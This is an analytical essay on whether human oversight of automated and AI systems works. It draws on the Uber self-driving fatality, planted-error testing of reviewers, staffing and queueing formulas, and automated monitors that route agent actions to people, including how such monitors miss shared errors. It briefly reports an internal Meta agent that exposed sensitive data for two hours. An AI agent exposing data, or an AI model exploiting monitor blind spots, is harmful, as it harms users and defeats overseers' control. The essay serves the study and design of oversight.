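One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that other people had designed the misleading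 control room and that managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters where the accident began.

The operators did make a mistake, but an investigation that stopped at that finding would have left the next crew with the same instruments. An insurer would make the same error if it disciplined a doctor for signing a bad denial but kept using the list that produced it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

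On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered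 them.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false, and to let the operator take over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, and by then it couldn't. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

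Only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

#### How Uber supervised its operators

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

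Uber's centre in Tempe had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. From the recordings it did check between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

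The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works). It said all three resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019). In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he describes the failures of both the operator and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

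#### Who answered for it

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no one else. The NTSB's findings about the company had little direct legal force, because the board doesn't assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

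Uber did face other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* says the company reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

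Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking up, and she broke a rule that Uber had taught her, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. There was no accountability gap, because she could have prevented the death and had to answer for it. But people at Uber had more ways to prevent it, and they could have protected everyone the fleet passed. They could have kept the second operator, checked the recordings or left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. The criminal case did not address those decisions.

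### Testing whether oversight is real

Before the crash, Uber could truthfully have said that a trained person supervised every car. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that appears to put a person in control but gives the reviewer no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls people who approve an agent's work under such conditions the loop's "decorative trim".

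Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test whether reviewers can slow, challenge and, if necessary, stop a system. They propose giving reviewers a minimum amount of time for safety-critical reviews, access to the original evidence, and clear routes for overrides and escalation. They also propose naming a person responsible for the whole system and setting failure thresholds at which the organisation must halt or withdraw it. Organisations would also measure how long reviews take, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many planted errors they catch.

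The planted errors are probably the most useful of these measures, because an override rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a company's reviewers override six decisions in every 1,000. They might have caught all six of the software's errors, or six out of ten. If the company plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 30, it can estimate that they catch about 60% of similar errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. It then has good reason to suspect that real errors are getting through.

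The result of testing reviewers with planted errors applies only to errors that resemble the planted ones. Staff tend to plant mistakes they already know about, and reviewers may recognise an artificial case. The company must also remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

A reviewer may catch an error and still be unable to correct it. To test this, the company would have to follow a sample of reviewers' objections and see whether they changed the outcome. It could also hold a drill in which a reviewer orders a halt, and time how long the system takes to stop. If the halt needs approval from a manager who is away for the weekend, the reviewer can't stop the system when it needs stopping.

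Vasquez would have passed some of these tests, because she had a brake pedal, a clear view and the authority to brake. A test might have revealed her inattention, but Uber already had the recordings it needed to detect that. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* is a perspective article with no new experiments, so it doesn't establish how common fictional oversight is or whether its proposed measures reduce harm. Companies could find out fairly cheaply by running the measures on their existing review teams.

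### Other reasons to keep people involved

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object to treating error correction as the only purpose of a person in the loop. In their account, a person may keep a service running when the software breaks down, explain a decision to those affected, slow a process that would otherwise move too fast, or treat someone with the respect that an automated refusal lacks. A person may also be there to take responsibility, or because a law protects the job.

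An employee who is about to lose her job may reasonably want to tell her side to a person, even if the software is right about the facts. This is a good reason to keep reviewers who catch few errors, and it is part of the unions' objection to automated dismissal.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price want legislators to decide which role a human reviewer should fill and then design the job for it. A reviewer who is there to listen to a worker needs time with them, and one who is there to correct medical errors needs the patient's file. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial can do neither. Unless they have real control, reviewers whose role is to take responsibility are the most likely to become moral crumple zones, meaning that they take the blame for the system's failures. This argument doesn't show that reviewers make a system safe, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price don't claim that it does.

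Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts much of the evidence about human failure but reaches a different conclusion than Green. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit officials' power without waiting for them to abuse it. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together.

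How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 40% of errors (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of errors will get past both. But if both see the same persuasive score first, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer may add very little. A rule that requires two reviewers therefore also has to keep their judgments independent.

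Laux also shares Green's interest in evidence. He said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He described a company that gives an overseer two sheets of instructions and ticks a box to say it has trained her. He said someone has to test her afterwards to know whether the instructions work. He would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way, but acknowledged that this is slow and expensive and that businesses may not wait for it.

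Green and Laux disagree more about what to do before the evidence is available than about reviewers. Laux would add safeguards to compensate for fallible overseers, while Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had justified it.

### What better resources would change

Green's case is weakest where oversight fails because reviewers lack time or information. If doctors approve bad denials because they don't see the files, giving them the files and 20 minutes per case should help. Poor results without that support are little evidence of what reviewers could do with it. Green's argument that oversight creates a false sense of security also depends on reviewers being ineffective, so much of it would no longer apply if a company could show that its reviewers caught most errors and overturned few correct decisions.

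Inattention is harder to fix. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that simulated pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors in the crash. It also noted that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at catching errors. The Mondaq commentary similarly argues that when an agent is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any particular result can seem irrational, and telling people to review carefully won't change that. But the crash also supports the case for more staffing, since a second person might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Resources help more when a company uses them to change the task, by adding a second observer or planting errors for reviewers to find, than when it uses them for more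 hours of the same watching.

Reviewers of individual cases can't fix some faults. If a hiring tool scores applicants on something unrelated to the job, an excellent reviewer can ignore the score, but then the company has no reason to use the tool. Green's first requirement, that an organisation justify using the system at all, applies however good its reviewers are, and so does his demand for evidence. A company that has paid for qualified reviewers and given them enough time should find it easier to show that they catch errors. If it can't, patients and applicants have little reason to rely on them.

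## The case for automated monitoring with people handling exceptions

If reviewers stop paying attention because the software is nearly always right, a company could stop showing them the decisions the software probably got right. An automated monitor would check every decision, and people would review only the ones it flags. Supporters of this arrangement think companies waste their current reviewers' time on decisions that need no review, and don't think companies need many more reviewers.

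In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made this argument in an interview for The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He said humans are "not terribly consistent", so a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his prediction that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

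Brandwine would still use human approval in selected places, but elsewhere he proposes "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records whether an employee did something or an agent did it on the employee's behalf. The agent works under narrow permissions and automated checks, and the employee who started it is accountable for the result.

Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, goes further in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He calls the idea that people can supervise such systems one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". But he says the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, people must set the rules and thresholds, and the system must log its actions so that people can inspect and reverse them.

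Both men's employers would profit if customers agreed with them. As Hembree points out, having a person approve every action would slow down the agents that Amazon wants companies to run on its cloud. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM on Amazon's side. But Hembree reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, which isn't quite what Amazon proposes.

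### What banks would save

Banks have a clear financial reason to want fewer human reviews. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for, make up 20 to 25%. When agents sign up new customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of cases.

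With those proportions, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10 to 12.5%, while halving the cost of human oversight would cut them by 35 to 37.5%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases become exceptions. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* says that replacing manual reviews can reduce quality-assurance costs by 20 to 30%.

These are a consultancy's estimates. The 70 to 75% figure applies to one kind of agent and excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. Tokens would cost much more for an agent that writes code.

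### How the arrangement works

A hypothetical bank uses AI agents to answer customers, issue refunds and make payments. It first ranks these actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB would also consider the money at stake and how uncertain the case is. He suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while an agent assembling documents under tight permissions may not.

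Reversibility is hard to judge because reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm. The bank can unfreeze a customer's card in a minute, but she may already have missed her flight. The law also requires human review of some decisions, whatever the monitor's score. In California, for example, medical-necessity denials must go to a licensed professional.

Next, the bank sets permissions. It might let an agent refund up to $50 but not change the account that receives a payment. Such limits take no reviewer time because the agent can't exceed them, but people have to set them correctly. When the Financial Times linked an outage at Amazon's cloud business to AI, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" instead, according to the blog Last Week in AWS.

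Within these limits, the monitor scores each action before it takes effect. The monitor may be a list of rules, a statistical model trained on past mistakes or a second language model that reads the agent's log. If the score is above a threshold, the system holds the action and sends it to a reviewer, who approves, changes or stops it. If an action is easy to undo, the bank may let it go ahead and have someone review it later that day.

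Actions below the threshold take effect without a reviewer. People then check a random sample of them, because otherwise the bank would learn about the monitor's misses only from complaints. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that network security teams already use sampling, sometimes logging only one data packet in 1,000.

### One million actions a day

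Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the bank's agents take one million actions a day and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 10,890 alerts a day, of which 900, or about 8%, are real and 9,990 are false. The other 100 harmful actions go through.

If an alert takes five minutes and a reviewer has six working hours a day, one reviewer can handle 72 alerts and the bank needs about 151 reviewers. Without the monitor, it would need nearly 13,900 to look at every action at the same speed. The monitor cuts the staff needed by about 99% and still finds 90% of the harmful actions. The bank stops all of those only if reviewers recognise every real problem they see. If they recognise only 80%, they stop 720 harmful actions and 280 go through.

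The number of alerts is:

alerts = N × [h × s + (1 − h) × w]

Here N is the number of actions, h the share that is harmful, s the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and w the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. When harm is rare, nearly all the alerts come from the second term, which counts false alarms, so w largely determines how many reviewers the bank needs. If the bank improves its agents until only 0.01% of their actions are harmful, it still gets 10,089 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of which involve harmful actions, and needs about 140 reviewers. If it leaves the agents unchanged and halves the monitor's false alarms, it needs about 82 reviewers.

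False alarms also weaken Brandwine's argument. He explains why people lose concentration by describing someone new to an emergency room who jumps at every beep, finds the patient fine each time and eventually stops responding. But those beeps come from automated monitors. The bank's reviewers would see about 11 false alerts for every real one. They could therefore develop approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows many repeated requests, much as they would if they had to approve everything.

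#### Moving the threshold

The bank can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will miss more of the actions it should flag. The table compares three invented settings on the same million actions.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are real | Harmful actions missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,699 | 41% | 300 | 24 |
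| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 100 | 151 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 50,930 | 2% | 20 | 707 |

Going from the high to the middle threshold catches 200 more harmful actions, at about four extra hours of reviewers' time each. Going from the middle to the low threshold catches another 80, at about 42 hours each. At $40 an hour, each additional catch costs the bank about $150 in the first case and $1,670 in the second. Whether the lower threshold is worth it depends on how much damage a harmful action does. If customers bear that damage, the bank saves money by choosing a higher threshold than it would if it had to pay for the damage itself.

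McKinsey's advice to reduce exceptions is ambiguous in the same way. A bank can reduce them by making its forms clearer and having its agents make fewer mistakes, or by raising the threshold. Both lower the cost of review, but raising the threshold also lets more harm through.

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the bank knows how many harmful actions its monitor misses. At the middle threshold, about one unflagged action in 9,900 is harmful. By the sampling formula given earlier, reviewers would have to check about 29,600 unflagged actions for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, which would take 14 people about a month, working every day. They could find more by concentrating on actions scored just below the threshold, but the bank would then learn little about harmful actions that the monitor scored as perfectly safe.

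### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for letting software direct people's attention comes from medicine. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either double reading or AI-supported reading.

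In the AI group studied in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas in the image. Radiologists were told to read the image without these marks first and then turn them on.

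The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, and which screening may have missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported them after the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
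|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false positives hardly changed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher than under double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, and its 95% confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, was entirely below that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributed the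 12% reduction to AI, but the interval includes zero, so the reduction may be due to chance.

This is much better evidence than a vendor's estimate, but it supports only part of the proposal. A radiologist still read every examination, including those with the lowest scores. The trial removed most of the second readings, which lowered the average from about 2.1 readings per woman to just under 1.2. In the invented bank, nobody reviews 99% of the actions. In Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, an outside expert likewise says the study reorganises radiologists' work and was not a proposal to replace them.

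The radiologists also rejected many of the software's warnings. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group. The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from sorting the examinations and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

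### Why companies rarely have these conditions

MASAI could count missed cancers because they are eventually diagnosed. The researchers identified cancers from patient records and the regional cancer registry, and pathologists confirmed those found at screening. Most companies have no comparable record of their errors. An employer doesn't find out that an applicant it wrongly rejected would have been good at the job, and an insurer learns of only a few of its wrong denials through appeals. Without such a record, a company can't tell whether its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions or 50%.

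Card fraud comes closer to the trial's conditions, because customers often notice payments they didn't make and tell the bank. A bank could randomly assign payments to the new arrangement or the old one and compare losses a few months later.

The trial also used the same version of Transpara and the same model of mammography machine for 20 months. According to McKinsey, agents in commercial use often need changes every couple of days as models, software and business requirements change. A bank that spent two years evaluating its monitor would get results about agents it no longer used. It would have to repeat at least a smaller test, perhaps with planted errors, after each important change.

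Fourteen of the 16 radiologists who read the images had more than five years' experience of screening, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They saw the images as well as the software's assessment, whereas a claims reviewer who sees only an alert and a risk score has much less information.

MASAI also had a fallback, ordinary double reading, which it used for the 342 examinations the software failed to analyse. The invented bank couldn't fall back on people in this way, because its agents take nearly 42,000 actions an hour and its 151 reviewers can check about 1,800 in that time. If the monitor failed, the bank would have to stop the agents or let them run unsupervised. The Swedish researchers also planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women, in case the results were bad. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported that the trial passed and therefore continued. The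 check is the kind of failure threshold that Kasneci and Kasneci want companies to set.

The results may not carry over to other settings, even within medicine. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a radiologist notes that American clinics typically use one reader, so they have no second reading to eliminate. Many companies likewise have one employee check each decision. They could reduce this work only by leaving some decisions unchecked, which MASAI didn't test.

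### What monitoring costs

A second AI system can check everything the first one does at little extra cost. The AI developer Anthropic uses classifiers to check its models' outputs for violations of its policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these classifiers initially added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on the small share that the cheap check flagged.

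Even a monitor that added 23% to token costs would be tolerable for McKinsey's customer-service agent. If tokens account for 20 to 25% of variable costs, it would raise total variable costs by only 5 or 6%. Computing costs are a weak objection wherever people account for most of the cost. The drawback of the cheaper design is that the expensive check is never run on anything the cheap one missed.

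Keeping records can cost more than scoring. A company may need to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call to reconstruct what an agent did. Srikumar and Nguyen consider this impractical at scale. They recommend recording less, and monitoring a loan check more closely than an agent that summarises meetings. But reviewers need those records to judge alerts. If thin logs increase the time to review an alert from five minutes to 15, the bank needs about 454 reviewers instead of 151.

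The reviewers also need to know the subject. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation during customer onboarding, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this work with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. That industry has had decades to improve its tools, so better software alone may not solve the problem of too many alerts.

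### When the monitor makes the same mistake

The hypothetical monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, but a bank would have measured that figure on mistakes it already knew about. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 harmful actions come from an outdated rule about proof of address that both the agents and the monitor rely on. The monitor catches none of those 300 and 90% of the other 700, so it misses 370 harmful actions instead of 100. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the monitor gives the actions that follow the outdated rule low scores.

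For example, software that checked van Terheyden's denial against Cigna's PXDX list would have found it correct, because his diagnosis didn't match. To notice the mistake, a monitor would have needed information from outside the list, such as his medical records or the results of external reviews.

Kazim's condition that the monitor be independent is meant to prevent this kind of problem, but a separate team or supplier isn't enough. Two language models from different companies may misread the same ambiguous clause in a policy, especially if both receive the same summary of the case. The two systems, like two human reviewers, have to fail on different cases. A company can test this by giving both systems the same set of known errors and counting how many both miss.

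A second monitor can be very useful if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose it checks the 10,890 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. Reviewers then get 2,853 alerts a day, 30% of them real, and the bank needs 40 people instead of 151, but missed harmful actions rise from 100 to 145. If the second monitor was trained on the first one's outputs, however, it might confirm nearly all the alerts and save reviewers almost no work.

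Some kinds of work are easier to check independently than others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that agents do well at software development partly because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output. Similarly, an automated monitor can run code to see whether it works, but when it checks a letter refusing a claim, it may be able to do little more than reread the same documents.

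### The state of the tools

In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that the infrastructure for monitoring agents "doesn't exist yet in any mature form" for the volume and complexity of their use in companies. Records of what an agent did are often spread over several companies that don't share them. Companies also have no common format for recording which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. An insurer whose agent uses another firm's model and a third firm's database may therefore be unable to trace a claim through the whole process.

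Meanwhile, agents are doing more things that need monitoring. Tools that can act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Google DeepMind, which has far more engineers for this work than an ordinary bank, expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its own internal agents.

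Monitoring tools may improve quickly, and regulators have begun to describe what the tools should do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, for example, has a framework for authorising, recording and escalating the actions of financial agents. But Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that later models may lack, so a monitor that works now may stop working. Until a company has tested a monitor on its own cases, it has little basis for removing the reviewers the monitor is supposed to replace.

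Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do is no substitute for monitoring them, because restrictions depend on someone predicting the failures, and monitoring exists for the ones nobody predicted. This is only partly convincing, because a monitor also depends on rules or past examples and may give a new kind of failure a low score. If reviewers judge each case without seeing the monitor's score, a random sample may be the company's only chance to find such a failure before customers complain, although Kazim says that no serious technology leader regards a sampled audit as real oversight of systems this fast.

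## How many supervisors are needed and how many there are

All the arrangements discussed so far need people to read every case, a random sample or the alerts from a monitor. Review capacity is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can properly examine in a given time. A company is short of supervisors when it sends them more decisions than that. Outsiders can seldom see either number, so most of the evidence comes from counts at a robotaxi operator, an AI developer and a medium-sized software company.

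### The staffing formula

The number of reviewers a company needs on a given day is:

reviewers = (decisions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ (minutes per shift × share of the shift spent reviewing)

The number of reviewers a company needs is the minutes of review work that arrive each day divided by the minutes one person can spend reviewing. At a hypothetical company, software makes 50,000 decisions a day and people review 10% of them, at six minutes each. That is 5,000 reviews, or 30,000 minutes of work. A shift lasts 480 minutes, but breaks, meetings and training take up 30% of it, which leaves 336 minutes for reviewing. Dividing 30,000 by 336 gives 89.3, so the company needs 90 reviewers.

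If decisions arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, a company that needs 90 reviewers each day has to employ 126, plus some more to cover holidays and illness.

The result is sensitive to every input. If people reviewed all 50,000 decisions, the company would need 893 reviewers on duty. If a proper review took ten minutes instead of six, it would need 149. If more meetings left reviewers with half their shift for reviewing, it would need 125.

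The formula also shows what happens if a company doesn't hire more reviewers. Suppose the software starts making 100,000 decisions a day and the company keeps its 90 reviewers. They can review 5% of decisions for six minutes each, review 10% for three minutes each, or carry on as before and let a backlog grow by nearly 5,000 cases a day. Customers will soon complain about the backlog, but they can't see the other two changes, so a manager has an obvious reason to prefer those.

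Minutes per review is the hardest input to get right. A company can time its reviewers, but they may take much less time than the job needs. At the speed Cigna's doctors worked, for example, the formula gives less than one full-time doctor for all the company's PXDX denials. Any company can make its staffing look adequate by putting its reviewers' current speed into the formula.

### Why a team with no slack falls behind

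The invented company's 90 reviewers can complete 5,040 reviews a day, only 40 more than they receive. If five are ill one day, the other 85 complete 4,760, leaving 240 cases unreviewed. The full team then needs six days to catch up, as long as nobody else gets ill.

Queueing theory gives a more general version of this problem. Take one reviewer who handles cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average wait before a review starts is:

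average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work fills. At 80% load, the average wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four review times. At 95%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 review times. If reviews take six minutes, the wait rises from 24 minutes to nearly two hours, although the reviewer has less than a fifth more work. Cases sometimes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can only catch up in the gaps between them. A fifth of the reviewer's time is free for this at 80% load, but only a twentieth at 95%.

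The formula describes an unfavourable case. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long. A shared queue shortens waits even more. With ten reviewers taking cases from one queue, the average wait is about 0.2 review times at 80% load and 1.7 at 95%, because a case waits only when all ten are busy. Large teams can therefore work closer to full capacity than small ones.

They lose this advantage if the reviewers can't replace one another. An online platform with one moderator for each of ten languages has ten queues with one person each, and an idle Finnish-language moderator can't help with posts in Greek. This is a good reason for Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act to require the largest platforms to report their moderation staff separately for each official EU language. A company-wide total could look generous even if one overloaded person handled all the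 posts in Greek.

The harm from a delayed review depends on what happens in the meantime. If the system holds a payment until someone reviews it, the delay inconveniences the customer. A threatening post that stays up until a moderator reviews it reaches more people the longer the review takes.

The formula also assumes that reviewers keep working at the same speed, but people facing a long queue often don't. Suppose the reviewer at 95% load cuts each review from six minutes to three. The load falls to 47.5%, and the average wait falls from 114 minutes to less than three. A chart of waiting times would show a large improvement, but not that each case now gets half as much attention. A short queue is poor evidence of adequate staffing unless the company also reports how long reviews take.

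### How many machines one person can attend

Someone who looks after robots or AI agents has a slightly different job from someone who works through a pile of claims, because each machine works alone for a while and then needs attention. The number of machines one operator can attend is called the fan-out. If a machine works alone for N minutes on average and then needs I minutes of attention:

fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

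If each machine works alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of a person's time, one operator can attend N ÷ I + 1 machines. The operator has time for N ÷ I others while the first machine works alone, and the 1 counts that first machine. For example, if an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's time, one person can attend six agents.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes the six agents never need the operator at the same time. If working times and attention times vary at random, several agents will sometimes need the operator at once, and at other times none will. The operator is then busy only 81% of the time, yet each agent waits nearly six minutes for attention on average. The agents spend about two thirds of their time working, instead of the five sixths they would if their requests never overlapped.

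Coding agents vary widely in how long they work alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, from early 2026. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. If a person spent 45 seconds checking each result (an invented figure), she could supervise two agents that work for 45 seconds at a time, or 61 that work for 45 minutes. But the longer stretch usually leaves much more to check. If she doesn't spend more time checking longer work, a high fan-out mostly means that she is reading less of it.

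An agent can also work alone for longer when people stop approving its individual actions. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. So many of them were still supervising the agent, but by monitoring its work and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

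The fan-out formula counts only the attention that a machine requests or that the operator plans to give. If an agent makes a mistake without any sign of trouble, it keeps working, and the formula counts that time as needing no supervision. A company that uses fan-out to set staffing levels therefore has to add time for finding mistakes the machines haven't flagged.

### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

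In February 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any given time. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per person on duty. The ratio for cars on the road would be lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

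The car sends these people a question when a situation is ambiguous, and one of them replies within seconds. The car can reject the advice, and it usually resolves the question on its own. Waymo said they "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" in case they need to intervene. Their job therefore differs from the one Rafaela Vasquez had in Uber's test car. Only a US-based event response team, which handles crashes and other incidents and is included in the 70, could move a stopped car.

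If all 3,000 cars were in use and the 70 people could keep up, the fan-out formula would imply that each car drove on its own for at least 42 minutes for every minute of help it received. The cars may need help much less often than that, but Futurism notes that Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its staff have to help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the 70 are overworked or mostly idle.

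The ratio also doesn't account for situations in which the car is wrong but detects no ambiguity. Uber's software repeatedly misclassified Elaine Herzberg without sending anyone a question. If a Waymo car made a similar mistake, more remote staff wouldn't help, because none of them would be watching. Waymo's safety therefore depends mainly on the car, as the company says, and the number of remote staff can't be used to judge whether the car is safe.

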